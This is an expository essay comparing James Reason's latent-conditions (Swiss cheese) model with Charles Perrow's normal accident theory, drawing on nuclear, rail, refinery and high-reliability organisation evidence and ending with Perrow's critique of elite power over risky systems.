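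He also called latent conditions "inevitable" in the same article in which he said that people could remedy them. The two statements are consistent if the first is about latent conditions in general and the second is about particular ones. Suppose that an organisation's decisions create 12 latent conditions a year, and that its inspectors find and fix 30 per cent of those present each year. The number will settle at about 40, because 30 per cent of 40 is 12. If they fix 60 per cent, it will settle at about 20. The inspectors can correct any condition they find, but the number never reaches zero, because the organisation's decisions keep creating new ones. Some new conditions may also come from the repairs.

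Inspectors tend to fix the weaknesses that are easy to see and cheap to repair, so those that remain after years of inspection will probably be harder to see or more expensive to repair. The number of known conditions could therefore fall a long way while the risk falls by less.

### What can the nuclear data show?

Reason's main statistical evidence came from 387 root causes that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had found in event reports from 1983 and 1984. He attributed only about 8 per cent of them to operators and concluded that most had begun in maintenance work or in managers' decisions.

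The figures support his conclusion about operators better than his conclusion about managers. Maintenance was not one of the categories. Deficient supervision and policy problems together made up 5 per cent of the human performance problems, which is less than 3 per cent of all the root causes. Many of the deficient procedures, the largest group, may have resulted from managers' decisions, but an analyst would have had to trace them back that far. The share of causes attributed to management therefore depends heavily on where the analyst stops.

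Researchers at a national laboratory in Idaho found a similar pattern in a later study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002). They examined 37 significant events at American nuclear plants and counted 270 human errors. Every event involved latent errors, which outnumbered active ones four to one overall. But the researchers had first excluded 11 other events in which human performance played no part. They also defined active errors more narrowly than Reason did, as those made while responding to the event. By their definition, the Eastern mechanics' failure to look for O-rings would have been latent, because it happened the night before.

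Studies like these show that operators' mistakes are a small part of what investigators find after an event. This is evidence against blaming the operator, but it does not show that latent conditions cause accidents, because nobody coded the plants where nothing went wrong. If nine plants in ten have deficient procedures, about nine in ten of the plants with accidents will have them too, even if procedures make no difference to safety. The coding also cannot show that anyone could have recognised the weaknesses beforehand. Reason understood this difficulty. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he observed that the deeper an accident investigation goes, the more latent factors it finds, so his main contribution was to propose that people find them in advance.

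### Reason's condition for failure

Reason wrote in 1990 that his idea would be worthless if people could identify latent conditions only in retrospect, in relation to the circumstances of a specific accident. He compared this possibility to what happened to accident proneness, an older theory that certain people are more likely than others to have accidents. That theory collapsed when researchers found that different people had the most accidents at different times, and that these people shared no clear personality type.

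To avoid the same fate, he wanted a general set of indicators for organisations, comparable to blood pressure or a white cell count. Researchers would then have to show that these were connected with accidents across many kinds of system. He did not claim to have done this, and in the same paper he called the pathogen metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and its terms "unacceptably vague". He worked on the problem in Tripod, a project funded by the oil company Shell that used general failure types as indicators.

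The paper cites one comparison that avoids the main weakness of the nuclear data. In 1983, Urban Kjellén, in Stockholm, compared safe and unsafe companies that were alike in other respects. Top managers' concern with safety distinguished the two groups best, followed by an effective safety information system. This supports Reason's emphasis on feedback. But the comparison did not directly count latent conditions, and a company with few accidents may find it easier to run a good information system.

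The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study bears more directly on whether people can find weaknesses in advance, because the latent errors it lists include failures to fix problems that someone had identified before the event. Eastern's managers also knew they had a problem with O-rings but misjudged its cause. Both examples suggest that some latent conditions do pass Reason's test, although recognising a weakness, understanding it and repairing it are separate tasks, and an organisation can fail at any of them.

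In 2006 Reason and his co-authors described the Swiss cheese model as "irrefutable by standard scientific methods". That is true of the picture, since someone who looks hard enough after an accident can always add another hole. But researchers could test the claim he made in 1990 by having inspectors score many plants against a fixed list of latent conditions before any accident, then seeing whether the plants with the worst scores went on to have more accidents.

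## What did Reason take from Perrow, and where did he part from him?

In his 1990 paper, Reason assumed that the more "complex, interactive, tightly coupled and opaque" a system is, the more latent conditions it contains. He cited Perrow's *Normal Accidents* for this assumption, one of five he made about latent conditions. In Perrow's theory, complexity and tight coupling together produce a class of accidents that good management cannot rule out. Reason instead held that the same two properties increase the number of latent conditions, which combine to cause accidents.

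This matters a great deal to the owner of a dangerous plant, who has to change the plant's structure or close the plant if the structure causes accidents. If the structure only adds latent conditions, inspectors have more to find but do the same work as inspectors anywhere else.

Reason did not explain why complexity should add latent conditions. A likely explanation is that a complex plant needs more design decisions, procedures and maintenance jobs, each of which can leave a weakness behind. But Reason's assumption concerns only the number of latent conditions, which is only part of Perrow's point. If two plants had the same number, Perrow would expect more accidents in the one with its equipment packed together than in the one with its equipment well spread out, because weaknesses in the crowded plant can affect one another.

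### Agreement about the danger, disagreement about control

Reason accepted much of Perrow's diagnosis. He wrote that accidents in well-defended systems come from an "unforeseen (and often unforeseeable)" combination of factors. He agreed that layers of safeguards make a plant hard for its operators to understand, and he thought further "engineering fixes" would no longer solve the problem. Perrow concluded that owners should simplify the most dangerous systems or give them up, but Reason wanted better ways of managing risk.

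Reason ended his paper with evidence against one of Perrow's main arguments, that no organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had studied American air traffic control, a Californian power company and two nuclear aircraft carriers. They found that the same staff switched between three ways of working. On an ordinary day, people followed rank and standard procedures. When work became hectic, authority passed to whoever had the relevant skill. If an air traffic controller had too many aircraft on the screen, for example, colleagues gathered round, watched for trouble and pointed it out, then left when the load eased. In an emergency, everyone took up duties they had rehearsed.

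These organisations seem to use both kinds of control, but at different times. That is a good answer to Perrow when people know which situation they are in. But in Reason's summary, staff adopt the emergency pattern on "unequivocal signs that a well-defined danger is imminent", and the operators at Three Mile Island had no such signs for more than two hours. Reason thought it was too early to tell whether anyone could build these habits into a new organisation.

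### What Reason may owe to Turner

Perrow's theory is mainly about how a system's parts fit together, while Reason's is also about how weaknesses build up over the years. The British sociologist Barry Turner had already described that build-up in *Man-Made Disasters*, published in 1978, six years before Perrow's book. The retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out his stages. At first, people regard the situation as normal, and they have accepted beliefs about the hazards and accepted precautions against them. Then, during an "incubation period" that often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. Finally, an incident sets off the disaster and exposes a gap in defences that everyone had thought secure.

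Turner gave several reasons why people miss the signs. For instance, they may focus on a conspicuous problem that hides a bigger one, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders.

Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that Reason turned Perrow's thesis into the problem of how holes in successive safeguards line up, and that he possibly turned Turner's incubation period into the idea of resident pathogens. Both claims are their interpretation of the history. The claim about Perrow has better support because Reason cited him, although the citation concerns the number of pathogens, not the holes.

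The evidence that Turner influenced Reason is circumstantial. Nick Pidgeon, a psychologist who worked with Turner, told Le Coze that he met Reason in the 1980s. But Reason's 1990 paper does not list Turner in its references, and Larouzee and Le Coze trace the pathogen metaphor to Reason's two years as a medical student. The image may have come from medicine and the underlying idea from Turner.

Reason later wrote that Turner had "laid the groundwork" for understanding how organisations break down. He thought Turner's emphasis on culture enriched the idea of latent conditions and did not necessarily conflict with it. Reason thus acknowledged that Turner came first, but did not say he had borrowed from him. Turner saw the resemblance too, and remarked that "one researcher" had since called the preconditions that build up during incubation "pathogens".

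### Organisational accidents and normal accidents

By 1997 Reason was using the term "organisational accident" for a rare but often catastrophic event with many causes, involving people at several levels of a company. SINTEF's researchers point out that this definition rests on who contributed to the accident and how widely they were spread through the organisation, while Perrow's definition of a normal accident rests on several failures interacting in a way that took people by surprise.

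Normal accidents are often organisational too, since an accident with many failures is likely to involve many departments. But a rail collision in Norway was organisational without being normal.

On 4 January 2000, a northbound train was due to wait at Rudstad station while a southbound train passed on the single track. The northbound train left too early, and the two collided near Åsta, killing 19 of the 86 people on board. The official commission could not establish whether a malfunction had briefly turned the signal green or the driver had passed a red signal.

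Either mistake should have been survivable, but other people's earlier decisions had left almost nothing to stop the trains. The line had no working system to brake a train automatically at a red signal. The control centre had no audible collision alarm, so the traffic controller noticed a warning on his screen only about a minute before the crash. The line was not electrified, so he could not cut the power, and the trains had no radios. Both crews had reported their mobile phone numbers, but the controller on the previous shift had not added them to the list, and the controller on duty could not find them in time.

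So many people in different parts of the railway contributed to Åsta that it clearly counts as an organisational accident. Yet the sequence was not surprising, because a similar collision had happened at Tretten in 1975 and several people had warned of another. SINTEF's researchers thought it would be hard to argue strongly that Åsta was a system accident. The railway was tightly coupled, since two trains on one track cannot swerve, but a single error was enough to cause the disaster. The line had too few safeguards, whereas Perrow worried about plants with so many safeguards that nobody could understand them.

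The opposite case, a normal accident that is not organisational, is harder to find, because almost any accident will look organisational to an investigator who traces its causes far enough back. The tanker that struck a misplaced wreck on the Mississippi comes close, since the main surprise was a path for oil that nobody had designed. But Reason would probably have asked who was responsible for the leaking seal between the pump room and the engine room.

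### Where they agree about the record

In *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*, Reason names Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* among the disasters that showed the danger of latent errors. Perrow wrote in his encyclopedia entry that none of these was truly a system accident, the kind his own theory describes, and neither was the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. He judged all four "clearly avoidable".

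At Chernobyl, for example, the test plan required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system. They later disabled the remaining defences as they struggled with an increasingly unstable reactor. Reason agreed that the operators had broken the rules, but thought nearly all such acts have earlier causes higher up in the organisation. Perrow also counted designers and managers among those at fault, but put more weight on the power and profit behind their decisions.

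In a passage that the *Barry Turner* retrospective quotes, Perrow wrote that the "vast majority" of disasters would have organisational and ultimately sociocultural causes, and that only a few would be system accidents. He and Reason therefore explain most past disasters in much the same way, so those disasters cannot settle the dispute between them.

Three Mile Island is the main accident that both men claimed as support for their theories. Reason could point to the valves that someone had left closed and to an indicator light that did not show a valve's real position. Perrow could answer that nobody had foreseen how these failures would interact. But he also admitted that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. The accident therefore cannot test his most alarming claim, that trying harder would not have been enough in the long run.

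### An illustration with pairs of latent conditions

The table uses invented numbers to show how the two theories fit together. In the earlier example, a plant's *m* latent conditions formed *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and every pair was dangerous. Here, only a share *k* of the pairs is dangerous, and staff stop most dangerous sequences before anyone is hurt. The last column gives the number of pairs that would end in harm if something triggered them.

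| Plant | Latent conditions (*m*) | Pairs | Dangerous share (*k*) | Dangerous pairs | Staff too late | Harmful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 780 | 5% | 39 | 10% | 3.9 |
| After inspectors remove half the conditions | 20 | 190 | 5% | 9.5 | 10% | 0.95 |
| Same, but more complex | 20 | 190 | 20% | 38 | 10% | 3.8 |
| Same, but also more tightly coupled | 20 | 190 | 20% | 38 | 50% | 19 |

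Reason's programme aims to reduce *m*. Removing half the latent conditions cuts the number of harmful pairs by about three-quarters. Perrow's advice aims to reduce *k* and give staff more time to recover. If the owner makes the plant more complex while inspectors are removing latent conditions, the rise in *k* can cancel nearly all of the gain. If the owner also removes the slack, the plant ends up with about five times as many harmful pairs as it had at the start, despite having half as many latent conditions.

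The arithmetic also gives Reason some support. Halving *k* only halves the number of dangerous pairs, so an equal proportional cut in *m* removes more of them. The advantage grows when an accident needs more conditions at once. Halving the conditions from 40 to 20 cuts the number of possible sets of three by almost nine-tenths, from 9,880 to 1,140. Reason's approach should therefore work best in plants with many safeguards, where one or two weaknesses are rarely enough to cause an accident.

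Perrow accepted that *m* matters. He thought a typical system accident happens without production pressure and without anyone having done anything seriously wrong. But he added that such pressure makes small failures more likely, which gives them many more chances to interact.

In a real plant, these quantities also affect one another. Reason assumes that greater complexity raises both *m* and *k*. A repair can remove one latent condition but connect two pieces of equipment that used to be separate.

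### Can people find latent conditions faster than they arise?

Organisations keep creating latent conditions, so *m* depends on how quickly they create them and how quickly people find them. Perrow and Reason disagree mainly about which happens faster in a complex, opaque plant.

Reason's own premises support some pessimism. Such systems contain more latent conditions, and their opacity makes those conditions harder for inspectors to find. The plant that acquired 12 latent conditions a year and fixed 30 per cent of those present settled at about 40. If greater complexity doubled the number acquired and halved the share fixed, the total would settle at 160. Those would form 12,720 pairs, about 16 times as many as before, even if *k* stayed the same. Reason could reply that better feedback would raise the share that inspectors find, and nothing in Perrow's theory limits how far it could rise.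 *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, an engineering critique of Perrow, similarly argues that his theory recognises the difficulties but is "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them.

Perrow described a case that suggests how badly inspection can go. In August 1985, about eight months after the Bhopal leak, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had a similar but smaller release, and hospitals treated about 100 people. The American workplace safety regulator had inspected the plant shortly before and declared it very safe. After the accident its inspectors returned, decided the plant had been an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company. Perrow saw this as judgement in hindsight. Reason's supporters could say that the first inspection was simply a poor one, but either way the inspectors did not recognise the danger in time.

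But Perrow also described a search that worked. Before 2000, many computers and embedded chips stored years in a form that could fail when the century changed. Organisations around the world tested and repaired them, and Perrow concluded that this had apparently prevented a worldwide normal accident. Many small failures still occurred, but they stayed isolated, which he took as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

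This case is about as favourable to Reason as any could be. Everyone knew what kind of fault to look for and the date it would matter, and programmers who knew about the problem could stop adding to it. With most latent conditions, inspectors don't know what to look for or when it will matter, and organisations keep creating new conditions while they search.

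## How well do the two theories stand up to evidence and criticism?

Perrow built his theory on Three Mile Island, and the theory seemed to fit few other accidents, so it would be seriously damaged if a critic could explain that one without it. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins tried to do this in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). He argued that the accident was not normal in Perrow's sense and that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain it. Such failures had already explained a wide variety of other disasters.

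### The warning from Davis-Besse

The best evidence for Hopkins's view comes from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio whose reactor had the same maker as Three Mile Island's. In 1977 its steam generators lost their water supply, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and failed to close. According to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an article on the pro-nuclear website Atomic Insights, the plant and its operators behaved for twenty minutes almost exactly as those at Three Mile Island later did. Then an operator, Mike Derivan, realised what was happening and acted in time to prevent a major accident.

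People in the industry had therefore seen the sequence before March 1979. Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, reports that the utility that ran Three Mile Island later filed a $4 billion claim against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, alleging that the regulator's failure to tell it about Davis-Besse had caused the loss. The Commission rejected the claim. The utility had a financial motive to exaggerate how much a warning would have helped, but a crew that knew about Davis-Besse would surely have suspected the relief valve sooner.

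Perrow had already conceded that the company did not try very hard, but he thought an accident would have come eventually even if it had tried harder. He also argued that the designers had never imagined steam in the reactor could give operators misleading information. Davis-Besse weakens that argument, because it was a working plant that had already behaved in much the same way.

Davis-Besse also gives Perrow some support. Its crew took twenty minutes to understand a combination of failures that puzzled the crew at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. By Perrow's definition, the Davis-Besse incident looks like a system accident that someone stopped in time. Hopkins is probably right that better communication could have prevented the repeat at Three Mile Island. But we can't tell from his explanation whether complex plants will keep producing new combinations of failures, or whether someone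 will recognise each one within twenty minutes.

### Do the accident records fit Perrow's chart?

If Perrow is right, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled should have more system accidents than others. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on the safety of complex systems, and her colleagues objected in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) that the records do not match his chart. They pointed out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and that airliners crash very rarely, although Perrow had put both in the most dangerous cell. Mining, which he rated lower, has a long history of fatal accidents.

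The point about mining does not count against Perrow, because he predicted system accidents and thought that most mining accidents were ordinary component failures. Airliners are harder for him to explain, because a technology with very few accidents of any kind must also have very few system accidents.

Leveson and her colleagues are more persuasive when they criticize how Perrow drew his chart. He compared industries with quite different hazards, and an accident at a candy factory will not devastate a town, however complex its machinery. He also gave each industry a single position, although engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a particular design. Shaba (2015), in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?*, makes a similar criticism of where Perrow placed chemical plants, which seem to him less tightly coupled than Perrow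 thought because they have built-in buffers.

A more basic problem is that Perrow may have judged the complexity and coupling of some systems partly from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents, as he admitted in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. If air traffic control had few accidents, for example, he might have assumed that it was not very complex or tightly coupled and then looked for evidence of this. The chart would then fit the accident record because he had used the record to draw it. He suggested testing the scheme with stricter measures and on systems he had not studied.

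### Wolf's study of refineries

*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984, and offered one. In a related study, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997.

Frederick Wolf tested whether interactive complexity and available resources could predict a refinery's reliability. He used resources as a factor associated with coupling, which is reasonable because Perrow had listed a lack of slack in supplies, equipment and staff as a sign of tight coupling. Wolf found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (p = 0.01). If there were no relationship, chance would produce a pattern at least that strong in about one study in a hundred.

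Perrow praised an earlier paper by Wolf and a colleague for measuring complexity and coupling effectively, and thought it supported and even extended his theory. Comparing only refineries also avoids the problem of comparing different hazards. But a statistically significant relationship can still be weak. With 70 refineries, a simple correlation of about 0.3 would reach this level of significance while leaving about nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

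Using resources to represent coupling also makes it hard to tell the two theories apart. A refinery short of money and staff has less slack, as Perrow would emphasise, but it is also likely to postpone maintenance and rush training, which would create latent conditions. Reason would therefore have predicted Wolf's result too. A link between resources and reliability also does not show that the unreliable refineries had system accidents, since a shortage of maintenance staff would cause many ordinary breakdowns as well.

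### Organisations that rarely fail

The Berkeley researchers whose work Reason cited studied organisations that should have had serious accidents if Perrow was right but had not. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how they worked. They began two or three years after Perrow's book appeared, with air traffic control, a power company and two aircraft carriers, and later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Over three years, three senior researchers joined the carriers for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned how the tower launched and recovered aircraft.

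The Berkeley group's best-known finding was that authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill when work became hectic. The 2010 loss of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig suggests why this matters. Shaba quotes an official account of the minutes after the well blew out, when an engineer was standing beside a switch that would disconnect the rig from the well. A colleague asked whether he had used it, and he replied that he needed permission. Someone else shouted that the rig's manager had to approve. The manager, dazed and struggling to see and hear, reached the bridge and yelled yes. In an organisation like those the group described, the engineer would probably have acted without asking.

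The group's choice of cases limits what its research can prove. According to Bourrier, the researchers deliberately picked organisations they already believed to be highly reliable. They would never have studied an organisation with the same habits and a terrible accident record, so the cases cannot show that the habits produced the reliability. Perrow also suspected that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied. But they had watched ordinary work at first hand, while Perrow and other critics relied mostly on documents written after something went wrong.

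Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubted that the chosen organisations were complex or tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors with controlled handovers, which gives them time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or send them elsewhere. The Berkeley researchers themselves had written that staff knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing", which would be impossible in an interactively complex system. If this criticism is right, the good records of these organisations support Perrow's theory.

 

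Dulac and his colleagues also doubted that other organisations could easily copy these habits. On a carrier in peacetime, the main goal is to launch and land aircraft safely, so few other goals compete with safety. The space shuttle programme had schedules and budgets to meet, and much of its technology was still uncertain. At any time, it had more than 3,000 waivers for a little over 4,000 critical components, allowing flights to go ahead with unresolved problems. If they are right, an organisation that had to understand everything before acting would never have launched a shuttle.

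### Sagan and the nuclear arsenal

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, compared both views with the same evidence in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. Bourrier credits him with presenting the Berkeley group as optimists and Perrow as a pessimist. Todd La Porte, who led the group, rejected the contrast and said people could regard the group's work as a continuation of Perrow's.

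According to Perrow's summary of the book, Sagan found the high-reliability view inadequate. Training was ineffective, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew made matters worse. Groups within the nuclear forces protected their own interests, and production pressures and "macho" values took priority over safety. This is strong evidence that high stakes do not always produce good habits, because few organisations have had more reason to acquire them.

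It is weaker evidence for Perrow's own theory. He thought complexity and tight coupling magnified the effects of group interests, and that this was another reason accidents were inevitable. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, replied that such additions replace the theory instead of expanding it. His objection is reasonable, since people can hide mistakes and protect their departments in simple organisations too.

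Near misses are also hard to interpret. Leveson and colleagues observed that readers could take Sagan's cases as proof of either good luck or good defences. The false alarm at NORAD, which went no further than bomber crews starting their engines, can be read either way too. Judging whether it was a narrow escape would require knowing how many safeguards remained and how likely each was to work.

### Was Perrow too pessimistic?

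Dulac and colleagues thought Perrow was wrong to consider only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts and safeguards. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate pieces of equipment or remove unnecessary complexity. They do not have to predict every accident to limit the harm. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink.

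This criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, who recommended simpler and more loosely coupled designs himself. The real disagreement is about how often such designs are practical. Leveson and her co-authors believe that these designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, although they accept that the simpler designs are often less efficient. Perrow expected companies to choose the more efficient designs.

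Leveson's group also accused both sides of confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its designers intended, but a system made entirely of reliable parts can still cause harm if the parts interact badly. Perrow defined system accidents in terms of failures, which seems to exclude such cases. He could answer that he counted faulty design as a failure, and that he listed the indicator light at Three Mile Island for this reason, even though it worked exactly as designed. But if every harmful interaction counts as a design failure, the word "failure" excludes little.

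### Is the Swiss cheese model a row of dominoes?

Leveson criticized Reason more harshly. Larouzee and Le Coze report that she called his Swiss cheese model another version of the domino model, published in 1931 by H. W. Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety. In Heinrich's model, a person's background leads to a personal fault, which leads to an unsafe act, then an accident, then an injury. Leveson objected that Reason's model also treats an accident as a chain of events, usually ending with an operator's unsafe act, and that it assumes the safeguards are independent.

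The criticism about independence is serious. Suppose an accident happens only if four safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four will fail only once in 10,000 times. But if a budget cut or some other shared cause disables all four once in 100 times, an accident is about 100 times more likely.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defended Reason in detail. One falling domino is sufficient to bring down the next, whereas in Reason's model, when one safeguard fails, the next normally holds. Each failure is therefore necessary for the accident but not sufficient to cause it. Hopkins added that the model does not require an unsafe act by an operator, and gave the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* as examples.

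Hopkins has the better argument about dominoes. He accepts that safeguards often depend on one another, and that the failure of one sometimes causes the others to fail, but says that this is not the fault of the model. That is a fair defence of Reason's theory, in which one bad decision by senior managers can weaken several safeguards at once, but a weaker defence of the cheese picture, because separate slices do not suggest that their holes might have a common cause.

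Larouzee and Le Coze make a related defence, arguing that Leveson and other critics concentrated on the simple drawing of 2000 and ignored Reason's earlier diagrams, one of which showed feedback with two-way arrows. They also consider the model systemic because it includes senior decision makers as well as front-line staff. But most people know only the simple drawing, and they don't always understand it. Larouzee and Le Coze cite a 2005 survey of health professionals who were comfortable using the model. Only half correctly read the arrow as a path towards an accident, and only 30 per cent recognised that a hole could represent an active error.

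### Could any evidence refute either theory?

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, concluded that Perrow's theory does not appear to be falsifiable. One reason is that a system that has had no accidents could still have one. For example, if the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation were 1 per cent a year, the chance of going 60 years without one would be about 55 per cent. Even at a risk of 5 per cent a year, it would be about 5 per cent. Sixty years without a detonation are therefore evidence against a very high risk, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

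Perrow argues that a catastrophe requires many conditions to coincide, so a record without catastrophes is even less informative. He gives the example of the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, which devastated the plant and part of the nearby town. It happened on a Saturday, when few workers were there and most of the townspeople were away shopping. A lack of catastrophes may therefore show only that accidents have happened when few people were nearby. But system accidents should still show up as smaller accidents and near misses, and a long record with very few of those would be evidence against his theory.

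Silvast and Kelman also point out that whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. At Three Mile Island, an analyst who looks only at the plant sees several small failures interacting in a way that baffled its operators, while one who includes Davis-Besse and the regulator sees a known danger and a warning that did not get through. Perrow and Hopkins could therefore agree on every fact and still classify the accident differently.

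Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, eventually concluded that normal accident theory "fails to explain any real accident". This criticism and the complaint that nothing could refute the theory can both come from its loose definitions. A strict reader can exclude every accident by finding a management failure in it, while a generous reader can include nearly every one by finding an unexpected interaction. Silvast and Kelman still thought people should teach the theory and consider it when designing technology, because society continues to build dangerous systems as though the theory were false.

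Reason's theory has a similar weakness, because an investigator can always find another latent condition after an accident. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason and his co-authors conceded that no "crucial experiment" could reject the Swiss cheese model, but said they had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. Other researchers warned in 2004 that investigations could become a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" even when ordinary human error was the main cause. Reason himself had written in 1997 that the search for causes remote from the accident might have gone too far.

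Hopkins recognises that every accident has an unlimited number of necessary causes. An injured worker, for instance, would not have been hurt if they had stayed at home. He recommends focusing on causes someone could have controlled, which is sensible advice for preventing accidents. But an investigator who lists only controllable causes will always conclude that someone could have prevented the accident. The method therefore cannot test Perrow's claim that some accidents are beyond anyone's control, which is a reason for caution about explaining Three Mile Island by management failure alone.

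### What a fair test would need

Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found that the arguments between Perrow's followers and the high-reliability researchers had changed remarkably little over the years. One reason may be that most of the evidence comes from past accidents or from organisations that researchers already knew had good records. Scoring plants before any accident happens would test Reason's claim about latent conditions, and could also be the first step in a fair test of both theories.

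The plants should have similar hazards, as a group of refineries might. One team would measure complexity and coupling from the design, for example by counting shared supplies and timing how long operators have to respond to a fault. Another team would inspect each plant for a fixed list of latent conditions. Neither team should know the plant's accident record or the other team's scores. This would prevent the circular reasoning that Perrow worried about and stop investigators from adding latent conditions to the list after an accident. The researchers would also have to decide in advance where each system begins and ends.

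They would also need to choose the right outcome. Injury rates can be misleading. Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* quotes Bill Hoyle, a former manager of investigations at the US Chemical Safety Board, as saying that BP's Texas City refinery had a very low injury rate while its process safety programme was "in shambles". Major leaks, fires and near misses would be better measures. Reviewers who did not know the scores could then sort these events into system accidents and component failure accidents.

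Studies comparing plants need to count near misses because disasters are too rare. If each plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year, a study of 100 plants over ten years would record about one. If each plant has a near miss once every ten years, the same study would record about 100. Suppose half the plants were complex and tightly coupled and had 60 of those near misses, while the other half had 40. That difference would be on the borderline of what chance could produce, so a convincing study would need more plants or more time.

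Both theories predict more accidents in complex plants, since Reason also expected such plants to contain more latent conditions. The most useful comparison would therefore be among plants where inspectors had found few latent conditions. If the complex, tightly coupled plants in this group had clearly more system accidents than the simpler ones, Perrow would have good evidence that careful management is not enough. If the two kinds of plant had similar accident rates, his case for abandoning such technologies would be much weaker. If the inspectors' findings did not predict accidents in any of the plants, Reason's theory would have failed the condition he set for it in 1990.

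## Does a focus on management hide who profits from risky systems?

A comparison of refineries could show whether complexity or poor management causes more accidents, but not who chose to run the refineries that way or who gained from it. Perrow cared about who chose and who gained, as well as about structure. In 2012 he wrote that he had not moved from a "power analysis" of organisations since 1986.

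The political half of Perrow's accident theory concerns elites, the powerful people in business and government who decide to build risky systems. They gain from running these systems fast and on a large scale, and they can often pass the losses to others. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, as quoted on a slide by CAIDA, an internet research group, Perrow wrote of "systems that elites have constructed, and thus can be changed or abandoned". After the nuclear accident in Japan, he called some risky systems "just too dangerous to exist" in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011).

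In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow suggested that elites keep building risky systems partly because catastrophes are rare. If a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year, an executive who runs it for ten years has about a 1 per cent chance of being in charge when one happens, while someone who lives next door for fifty years has about a 5 per cent chance of being there.

### Why do preventable accidents still happen?

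Perrow thought that companies could prevent most accidents, and he gave three reasons why they didn't: production pressure, investigations by interested parties, and what he called the "socialization of risk".

Perrow believed that global competition, privatisation and deregulation were increasing production pressure. He wrote that accidents at American petrochemical plants had been rising, apparently because companies were giving work to non-union contractors instead of hiring more unionised staff. The contractors' workers had little experience, training or pay, and they did the riskiest jobs, during maintenance and shutdowns. The industry's safety statistics left out their deaths, so a company could cut its costs and keep a good published record while the work became more dangerous. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), Perrow also thought normal accidents were less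 likely where employees have strong representation.

Investigators often have a stake in what they find. Blaming an operator is cheaper than an overhaul, and regulators may depend on politicians who depend on the industry. Perrow (2011) described how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sharply increased its inspections after some embarrassing near misses. Senator Pete Domenici, who had received large campaign donations from the industry, then threatened to halve the agency's budget unless it reduced inspections, and the agency complied. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019), a discussion of Perrow's work, notes that complexity and coupling are only incidental to his account of regulators. He blamed industry influence, politically beholden commissioners and a shortage of inspectors.

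Perrow used "the socialization of risk" to mean that the public bears the losses from accidents while others keep the gains. His example was a large reinsurance company, which insures other insurers. It collected premiums in many currencies and found that it could earn more by trading those currencies than from insurance, so it hired more financial staff and cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had too little time to judge the risks, and the company encouraged them to accept dangerous properties because each one brought in more premiums to trade. Losses from fires and explosions rose, but the trading profits more than covered them.

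If the extra claims cost such a company $5 million a year and the extra trading earns it $8 million, it gains $3 million a year, whether the additional fires cost the neighbours nothing or $50 million. Perrow did not name the company or give figures, so his example explains the mechanism but does not show how common it is. He proposed making companies bear the costs of their own accidents, which depends partly on legal liability.

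Perrow objects to managerial explanations because, if every accident is treated as a lapse that managers can correct, they correct it and carry on, and nobody asks whether the activity should continue. After the 1985 leak at Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia, the company paid a trivial fine and promised to store only as much toxic gas as production needed, but it soon went back to storing large amounts. In 2008, when Bayer owned the plant, an explosion killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000 gallons of the gas.

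This case only partly supports the complaint. Somebody did ask how much gas the plant should hold, and the answer was sensible. But the promise failed because nobody enforced it, so the case is better evidence for Perrow's point about weak regulators.

### Plans with no basis in experience

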